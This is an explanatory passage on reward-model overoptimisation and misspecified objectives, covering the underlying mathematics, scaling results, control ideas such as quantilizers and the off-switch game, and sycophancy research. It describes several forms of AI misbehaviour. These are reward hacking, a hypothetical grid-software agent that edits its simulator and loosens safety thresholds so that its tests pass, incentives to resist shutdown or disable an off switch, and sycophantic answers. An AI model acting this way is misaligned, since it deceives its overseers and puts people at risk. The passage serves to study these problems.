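Suppose 10 percent of the starting model's answers have a flaw, and the reward model scores flawed answers 1 and sound answers 0. With k = 1, the average of g × exp(kr) is 0.1 × 2.718, or 0.272, and Z is 0.272 + 0.9, or 1.172. The share of flawed answers rises to 0.272/1.172, or about 23 percent. The table also gives the drift, or *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's answers.

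| Penalty weight β | Pressure k | Flawed share | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 69% | 1.0 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 94% | 2.0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 1 means that 73 percent of annotators preferred the flawed answer. A much weaker bias can have a similar effect. The slight preference for jargon in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data gives a gap of only about 0.18. If jargon-heavy answers start with a 10 percent share and differ from the others in nothing else, they reach 21 percent at k = 5 and about 79 percent at k = 20. A k of 20 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.05. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the best possible results for weights from 0.01 to 10 in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and real training only approximates the ideal solution,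 so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the starting model. If that model almost never gives the flawed answer, the probability of that answer is still small after being multiplied by 148 (the factor at k = 5).

Light training can also mislead developers about what heavier training will do. Suppose again that 10 percent of answers are flawed and sound answers score 0, but now nine in ten of the flawed answers score −1 and the other one in ten scores 3, for an average of −0.6. At k = 0.3 the flawed share falls slightly, to 9 percent, and a developer who checked then might conclude that training was removing the flaw. But the share is 21 percent at k = 1 and 99 percent at k = 3, because training favours the few flawed answers that score 3 more strongly as k rises.

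### Picking the best of many answers

Developers can use a reward model without any further training. In *best-of-N* selection, the starting model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose each answer has a 10 percent chance of being flawed and flawed answers always score higher than sound ones. The system then returns a sound answer only when all N are sound, which happens 0.9ᴺ of the time. It therefore returns a flawed answer about 34 percent of the time with N = 4 and about 81 percent of the time with N = 16.

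Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a flawed answer that scores 0.01 higher is chosen as often as one that scores 1 higher. Shapira and colleagues derived a matching covariance identity for best-of-N, which replaces exponentiated reward with the answer's rank among the starting model's answers, raised to the power N − 1.

If no two answers tie, the drift from best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 1.8 for N = 16 and only about 10 for N = 60,000. Each extra unit of drift requires nearly three times as many answers.

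### The rise and fall of true quality

Asking people to judge the true quality of answers is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of those judgments to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score.

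The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score being optimised went on rising. With d for the square root of the drift, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a determines the early gain and b the later damage. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that value of d, where the drift is four times what it was at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the drift at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for N up to 60,000.

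Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality held up better as optimisation increased. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its quality peaked at about the same drift. This is mildly reassuring, since more capable models might be expected to exploit errors faster, but the researchers compared only two sizes.

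Regressional error alone can't explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the real gain for each point of score is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When true quality and the error in the score vary equally, half of every point gained in the score is real improvement, so quality still increases. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in quality mainly to extremal failure, in which a pattern that holds for ordinary answers breaks down for extreme ones. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and training may then push answers past the length at which this stops being true.

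The experiment leaves out errors in the annotators' own judgments, because the gold model's judgments were correct by definition. The results therefore show only what happens when a reward model imperfectly copies its annotators. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation, and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp as an example of what their setting can't capture. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

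### What later work changed

Methods that skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on people's comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

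The 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how much the amount of feedback matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift allowed. Extra drift is useful only until K reaches about ln M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it supports about twice the drift and raises the best achievable gain by only about 40 percent.

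They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 99 percent of the variation in peak quality for their smallest reward model, but a curve based on ln M without the square root fitted almost as well. A curve proportional to M fitted far worse. Growth was also slow when they randomly reversed a third of the labels. They have not yet tested human preferences or models trained by reinforcement learning, since their experiments only selected or reweighted answers.

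Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that, in general, the best possible gain in reward is β times the sum of two drifts, one measured from the new model to the starting model and the other in the opposite direction. In the worked example with β = 1, the drifts are 0.073 and 0.059, and their sum, 0.132, equals the rise in the average score. Researchers had previously treated the best possible gain as proportional to the square root of drift, which is true only in special cases such as bell-curve rewards.

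Before any training, the team could estimate this limit from about a thousand of the starting model's answers per prompt. In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-N came close to the limit, but three common training methods fell well short. Approaching the limit at high drift took almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which is impractical for a product. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning drifted far more than best-of-N for the same improvement. The same amount of drift can therefore involve different amounts of exploitation, and a cap on drift that was safe with an inefficient training method may not be safe with a more efficient one.

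### When the drift penalty protects

In the worked example, the penalty limits how much training increases the share of flawed answers, but every value of β still leaves that share above 10 percent. This is because the penalty depends only on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on the answer's quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the harm from an error in the reward depends exponentially on the error divided by β. In the example, halving β squares the factor by which training multiplies the odds of a flawed answer.

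Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given drift, models trained with and without it had about the same gold score, though the penalised models scored higher on the reward model being optimised. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds generally, a penalty helps when it stops the model near the peak of true quality. Finding that peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward model.

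Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the penalty can fail completely if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose a model answers as before, except that it occasionally gives an answer with an enormous undeserved score. Scoring 1,000 on 1 percent of answers adds about 10 to the average, and so does scoring 100,000 on 0.01 percent. The table shows the approximate drift in both cases if the starting model's chance of scoring above x is 1/x³ (a heavy tail) or exp(−x) (a light one).

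| Tail of the scores | Score above 1,000 on 1% of answers | Score above 100,000 on 0.01% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, 1/x³ | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Light, exp(−x) | 10 | 10 |

With the light tail, the more extreme answers start out so improbable that the drift stays at about 10. With the heavy tail, the drift shrinks towards zero, although the average score still rises by at least 10. A developer who watched only drift and reward would see a large improvement from a tiny change, while at least 99 percent of the answers were exactly as good as before. The paper's title refers to this possibility that the reward can rise without limit while the model does no better than the one training started from. The theorem proves that such models exist, but whether training finds one depends on the details of the search.

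Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for light-tailed errors. If such errors are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Other work covers the cases between these results. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, then becomes useless and eventually harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that optimisation is harmful when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's. In that case, among the top-scoring options, a higher score goes with a worse outcome.

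Whether the error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy its tail is. In one of Kwa's counterexamples, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact except for middling answers, those within 1 of the average, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The score is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have a light tail. But a score of 8 is far more likely to come from a middling answer with a large positive error than from one that really is 8 standard deviations above average. Selecting ever higher scores therefore ends up selecting middling answers.

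Kwa and colleagues also examined two public reward models. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores but found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, at a drift of more than 13. So heavy tails probably don't explain the fall in quality that Gao's team measured, unless OpenAI's reward models differed from the public ones. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier cause is that error and quality are dependent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse.

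Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tail failure, and may have little downside for a chatbot. The paper's counterexample is a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses have heavy tails. With a capped reward, the agent would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one, so it would have no incentive to avoid the worse of the two.

### What several reward models can and cannot do

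Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores. Suppose one of four reward models has a quirk that gives flawed answers an advantage of 1, and the other three score flawed and sound answers equally. Averaging cuts the advantage to 0.25, and at k = 5 the share of flawed answers rises from 10 percent to 28 percent instead of 94 percent. If all four have the quirk, the average still gives flawed answers an advantage of 1, and their share still reaches 94 percent.

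Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a general version of this. As the number of reward models n grows, the outcome approaches that of training on their common average, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Adding reward models therefore removes the problem if that average is right, but if the models share a bias, it only makes training follow the bias more reliably. Eisenstein and others had seen this in experiments and called it "herding". Developers often build all the reward models from the same language model, which makes shared errors likely. Using different language models would help with those errors, but not with mistakes that most annotators made.

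*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives a formula for how quickly the benefit of adding models runs out, with the same form as the one for correlated judges. If each model picks the right one of two answers 84 percent of the time, ten models with independent errors, combined well, would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, ten would be right 91 percent of the time, and adding more could not raise that above about 92 percent.

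Their remedy is to weight the models unequally, using a small set of questions with known answers. A model that tends to favour wrong answers can get a negative weight, so that its approval counts against an answer. In tests on science questions with pictures and on school mathematics, this made the combination more robust to bad rewards. The method depends on having checked answers, which are easy to get for school mathematics but much harder for medical advice or political questions.

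## When optimising a flawed objective does serious harm

An error in the score becomes dangerous when three conditions hold. Raising the score must use up something people value that the objective leaves out, the system's actions must reach far enough to do lasting damage, and the optimiser must be strong enough to find states that nobody would reach by accident. By contrast, a chatbot that training has pushed towards jargon is annoying, but people can ignore it. The CoastRunners boat found a strange way to score, but its route affected nothing outside the game.

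### Worse than having no system

Most theory compares a system with the best possible one, but both a modest benefit and a disaster can fall far short of the best. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the worst possible outcome is also a poor comparison, because only a malicious system would aim for it. People who cut down a rainforest, for example, do terrible harm to its animals, but less than if they had set out to torture them.

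Their definition uses two other reference points. The *baseline value* is how well things would go if nobody deployed the system. The *orthogonal value* is how well things would go if events had no connection with what people want. A system is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

value achieved ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value)

A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. In the researchers' toy world, the baseline is about 7.8, with 4.1 from what people have already achieved and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so a system that achieves only 3.9 has undone half of the benefit. In another of their examples, a player spends a very long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. Replacing every block with a random one would leave nothing the player wanted, but a city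 of giant spiders would be even worse for a player with a phobia of them.

By this measure, a flawed objective can do most damage where people have already arranged things well.

### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) represents the state of the world as a list of attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but increasing one uses more of a limited stock of resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to increase that objective's value.

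If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The total value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

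2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of an attribute doubles the resources it requires. The best state divides the resources equally, with x and y both at log₂ 10, or about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the objective is happiness alone. The table shows one route the robot might take, starting with both attributes at 3.

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
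| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty traded for happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| More beauty traded | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Beauty at its floor | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| If the floor were −5 | 4.32 | −5 | −0.68 |

At first the proxy works, because the robot uses resources that nobody else needed. After that, each gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty than the one before, and losing the last five units of beauty adds only 0.07 units of happiness.

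Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which such losses have no limit. For every level of total value, the set of states that are worth at least that much and satisfy the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must be *compact*. This means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, any large enough change must either exceed the resource limit or push total value below the chosen level. The theorem shows that this condition holds exactly when optimising every objective that omits an attribute can cause an arbitrarily large loss, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

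The condition usually holds when returns diminish. Neth gives an example where it fails. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, the total value is x + 2y and the objective is y. Each unit of x that the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. People therefore do better the harder the robot optimises, even though the objective omits x.

How far the omitted attributes can fall can matter more than which ones the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content and has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, so the best state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two fall to zero, the total ends at about 14.1. In the researchers'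 simulation, value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers chose. Even so, losing about 30 percent of the best possible total is much less serious than an unlimited loss.

### A single error among many states

An objective can also go wrong without omitting anything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies how closely an objective must match human values for strong optimisation to be safe.

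They define an optimiser as a rule that takes an objective, a starting distribution over states of the world and an amount of optimising power, k, and returns a new distribution. When k = 0, the distribution stays the same. As k rises, the average score never falls, and as k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states whose scores are as close to the maximum as you like. The exponential reweighting that RLHF approximates is one such optimiser.

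An objective is *catastrophic* in their sense if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, the average human value falls to that of the worst state as k grows. It is η-catastrophic if the average ends at or below some level η. (Here η is a level of value, whereas Marklund and colleagues use it for a degree of loss.) An objective that does serious harm under most optimisers but not all doesn't qualify.

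Cross and colleagues suppose that a world has a finite number of states, that people score each state from 0 to 1, and that training guarantees the objective differs from those scores on at most a share β of the states. If people give no state a perfect score, a single error can cause a catastrophe, because it may give the worst state the highest score. Developers can therefore rule out every catastrophic objective only by making β so small that it allows no errors.

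A catastrophic objective is a little harder to produce if some states are perfect, meaning that people give them a value of 1. The objective must then underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one, or an optimiser could stop at a perfect state. With m perfect states and at least three different levels of human value, a catastrophic objective requires m + 1 errors.

In the researchers' example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. Turning delays a train compared with going straight, and if both trains turn, they crash.

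| Switches | Human value | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The objective matches human values in three of the four states. If the four states start out equally likely, exponential reweighting raises the probability of a crash from 25 percent to 70 percent at k = 10 and 99 percent at k = 50. Adding switches makes the error harder to find. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so an objective could match human values in about 99.9999 percent of them and still give the highest score to a crash.

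"Catastrophic" here means the worst state the system can bring about. If the switches could only delay trains, the theorem would still hold, but the worst result would be a late train. The mathematics gives us a strong optimiser, but how much harm that optimiser does depends on what the system controls.

Cross and colleagues also proved that when states vary continuously, no error rate above zero rules out a catastrophic objective. Their proof adds a very thin spike to the human values at the worst point. A thin enough spike keeps the share of errors within any permitted limit, however small.

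### Whether training would produce a harmful objective

Cross and colleagues accept the objection that nobody trains an objective by adding a spike at the worst point. They describe their construction as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They also say that their results don't give a probability of catastrophe. Estimating one would require knowing how often training produces each possible objective.

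One reply is that ordinary errors can have the same effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an objective that gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state, as if that state were valuable in itself. In its example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent then spends a long time in an ordinary state. The faulty objective also gives M/20 for every step spent at the intermediate state. If each visit to the goal takes up more than about 20 steps, the agent earns a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate state, so it never goes on to the goal. People often approve of progress towards a goal, so their feedback could plausibly contain this error.

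Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer a more general reply in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They imagine a very capable coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and the results of simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that its code still passes, which makes a large blackout more likely. Developers could fix this objective once they noticed the problem, but the difficulty is excluding every such strategy in advance.

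The researchers put a lower limit on the information that a safe objective needs to contain:

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective. If outcomes are worth up to 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, a safe objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so getting that many from human comparisons alone would cost billions of dollars at the prices Lambert reports. InstructGPT's reward model used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

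This proves more than the existence of a harmful objective. It shows that safe objectives can be so rare that finding one takes a great deal of evidence. But the theorem assumes that the agent can't infer anything about one outcome's value from another's. In practice, people who object to one blackout will object to the next, and a language model has already learned a lot about human preferences from text before any annotator makes a choice. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that p could still be tiny, because the outcomes in a group may all be attainable in the same environments and unattainable in the others. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. These theorems therefore don't settle how dangerous a learned objective is likely to be, since that depends heavily on how well it generalises.

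### Other kinds of proxy

Neth objects that the model of omitted attributes covers only one kind of proxy. An objective might include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or track something that people don't value but that usually goes along with what they do value. Cross and colleagues respond by studying *tradeoff proxies*, objectives that rise with every attribute people value but may trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

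Their result concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people. In one of their examples, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its objective increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some objectives of this kind still lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many cheap meals as possible.

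This kind of error is often milder than omitting an attribute. In the happiness and beauty example with both floors at 0, the worst points on the frontier have a total value of 4.25, compared with 0 for the worst feasible state. An objective that counts happiness twice as heavily as beauty reaches a total of about 6.47, less than 3 percent below the best. An objective that adds the two with fixed weights drives beauty to its floor only if it counts happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty.

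Neth shows that the theorem about omitted attributes already covers some proxies that are merely correlated with what people value, because the proof requires only that the objective rise with the attributes it mentions. Neth has two further objections to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem. First, it guarantees harm only if floors are low. With both floors at 0, a robot that starts with happiness and beauty at 2 ends with a total of 4.25, slightly better than the 4 it started with. Second, the compactness condition rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. Rescaling the totals to lie between 0 and 1 would violate the condition without changing which states are better or how the robot behaves.

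Neth instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. If the condition holds, complete optimisation leaves people worse off than they started. It holds from a start of 3 and 3, since 6 is more than 4.25, but not from 2 and 2. The condition is plausible wherever people have already put effort into things that nobody measures. However, it covers only the result of complete optimisation, which might take longer than anyone lets the system run.

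### How fragile human values are

A claim from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) underlies these models. He wrote that any future not shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

*On the fragility of values*, an online post, argues that optimising a flawed objective can still turn out well. Suppose U is a complete and correct statement of human values, and an AI system maximises U plus some unrelated goal W. As long as U can be increased a lot without reducing W much, the world will still be good. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has defined them, but that defining them is the fragile step.

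The two-attribute example supports this. If we add a third attribute that people don't care about, with the same costs and a floor of 0, and make the objective the sum of all three, happiness and beauty reach a total of about 5.47, compared with 6.50 if the useless attribute stayed at its floor. That is a real loss, but the objective that omitted beauty did worse. Human feedback seldom specifies anything completely, however, so developers have most reason to worry about the step that the post calls fragile.

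People produce many things in large quantities, such as carbon dioxide, without trying to maximise them. Likewise, if happy people tend to make beautiful things, an objective that mentions only happiness may produce beauty as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that the robot can always gain by giving up some of an attribute that its objective omits. The assumption becomes more plausible as the optimiser gets stronger, because a weak optimiser may get happiness only through the usual activities, while a strong one may find a more efficient way that produces no beauty. Even for a strong optimiser, there might be some omitted attributes that it can't give up efficiently.

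### Why many objectives might favour resources and resistance

A capable system can usually pursue a long-term goal better with more money, computing power or information, and it can't pursue the goal at all once someone has switched it off. It therefore has an *instrumental* incentive to seek resources and resist correction, meaning that these help it achieve its goal even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. More resources let the system affect more people, and resistance to correction makes its mistakes harder to reverse.

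Many different objectives might have this effect. Suppose switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among nine others. If its objective is equally likely to rank any of the ten outcomes highest, there is a nine in ten chance that staying on is best for that objective. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends this kind of argument to decision rules other than strict maximisation.

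Critics can reply that developers don't draw objectives at random. Training could penalise a system for avoiding shutdown, and a system with a short-term task gains little from long-term power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents normally have settled goals, which give them a reason to resist being overruled. It also describes a rival view from AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference in training may make it stable. The conjecture then depends on that training failing to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown in tests, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

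### Limiting the search

If strong optimisation would turn a small error into a disaster, developers can optimise less strongly. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top share q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous and q is 1 percent, the chance of choosing a disastrous action is at most one in 10,000. This limit holds even if the objective gives disastrous actions the highest scores, in which case a maximiser would choose one every time. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one.

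The protection weakens with repetition. A quantilizer that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, has about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. *Embedded Agency* also asks where the trusted distribution would come from. A language model's starting model could provide it, but only if its ordinary answers are safe enough. Somebody also has to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could adjust a similar threshold as it gains experience.

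Marklund and colleagues proved that, however little information developers can supply about human values, there is some objective and some limited amount of optimisation pressure that improves on an uninformed system. The proof assumes that some of the best uninformed actions turn out better than others. This is also an existence result, so it doesn't tell developers where to stop optimising.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting optimisation would reduce performance too much, because it restricts good plans along with bad ones. The report is more favourable towards *myopic* training, which ignores the consequences of an action beyond a short period. This removes the reward for elaborate plans whose benefits come later. Farquhar and others found that combining myopic training with an overseer's approval of the agent's actions can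 prevent multi-step exploits in language models. A single harmful action with an immediate benefit could still earn a reward, and the method relies on the overseer being able to judge what the agent does.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people regularly update the objective to include the attributes that matter most at the margin, meaning those that add the most value for the resources they use. In the two-attribute example, once happiness has reached 4 and beauty has dropped to 2, giving up a little happiness frees enough resources for four times as much beauty. A designer who switched the objective to beauty at that point would increase the total value.

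They proved that this works near the current state under certain conditions: the robot must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. If it can destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in score, the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining updates with a rule that the robot keep all the omitted attributes fixed leads to the best possible state. People must also remain able to change the objective, so the proposal assumes that the robot doesn't resist correction.

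Neth points out that the method requires people to measure things they left out because they couldn't measure them. A designer who knew how much beauty mattered at every moment would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests a less demanding version, in which designers optimise the best available proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving, but it can still fail if the damage appears late or if people can't tell whether the system caused it. Stopping and revising the objective is often practical where mistakes are visible and reversible, such as in ranking news articles, but it gives much less protection against a blackout that happens without warning.

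### Treating feedback as evidence

A more ambitious proposal is that the system should never treat the score as its final goal. In *inverse reward design*, a system treats the objective it receives as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. In an *assistance game*, a person and a system share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, and the system learns about it from what the person does. In the landlord example, a system that treated both fixing leaks and clearing repair requests from the queue as possible objectives might ask before closing thirty requests without any repairs.

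Uncertainty can also give a system a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, proposing the action is worth 6 on average, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

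If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, proposing the action is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot should wait only if it thinks e is below 40 percent. A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the person might make a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that this choice depends on five statistics. *The Veto Variable* adds that a robot with another way to learn what the person wants might disable the switch and use that method before deciding.

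Developers could instead build acceptance of correction into the objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in a version of the off-switch game, a small set of separate objectives guarantees this acceptance. The set includes objectives for truthfulness and for keeping the off switch working. The proof applies only if the system actually maximises those objectives and their definitions fit the world it operates in, and someone still has to specify what counts as a working switch.

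The most serious objection to relying on uncertainty is that the system's model of people may be wrong. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that the guarantee of deference requires a correct model of the possible goals, and that the guarantee becomes unreliable if the system assumes people may act against their own interests. More feedback won't necessarily help. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer the wrong answer to a medical question because the same illusion misleads them. If the system starts undecided and assumes that each annotator has an independent 60 percent chance of being right, it will calculate odds of (0.6/0.4)⁶⁰, or about 37 billion to one, in favour of the wrong answer, and will expect almost no benefit from asking a doctor.

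Now suppose the system instead allows for the shared illusion in the earlier voting example, where annotators are right 20 percent of the time on one question in five and 70 percent of the time on the rest. An 80 to 20 split is then more typical of an illusion than of an ordinary question, and the odds are about three to one that the answer most annotators rejected is correct. The same 100 choices lead to opposite conclusions under different assumptions about human error, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

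## Flattering answers: a shared preference that became a harmful objective

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The chatbot could agree and add some pleasant detail, or it could explain that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its judgment worse. Human feedback can encourage it if annotators choose the agreeable answer too often. Researchers have looked for this bias at each stage of the process, from annotators' choices to reward models, training runs and a product with hundreds of millions of users.

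### How much people favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found all of them sycophantic. For example, the assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when users challenged its answers.

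To test whether human feedback encouraged flattering answers, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons that annotators had made for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the annotators' choices when the others stayed the same. No feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

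Even a six-point advantage can be harmful, because heavy training can make a slightly preferred trait dominant, as it can with jargon. If agreeing answers start with a 10 percent share, win 56 percent of comparisons with other answers and differ from them in no other way, their share rises to 93 percent at an optimisation pressure of k = 20.

Sharma's team also wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually favoured a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd-workers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096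 attempts and the workers couldn't look anything up. But they were judging somebody else's misconception, which should have made them more reliable than the user who held it.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. For example, best-of-N selection made the model less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but reinforcement learning made it more likely to. The model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't be the only cause.

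Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They studied three sets of human comparisons, including the Anthropic data that Sharma's team had used. They had a language model judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery.

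| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd-workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
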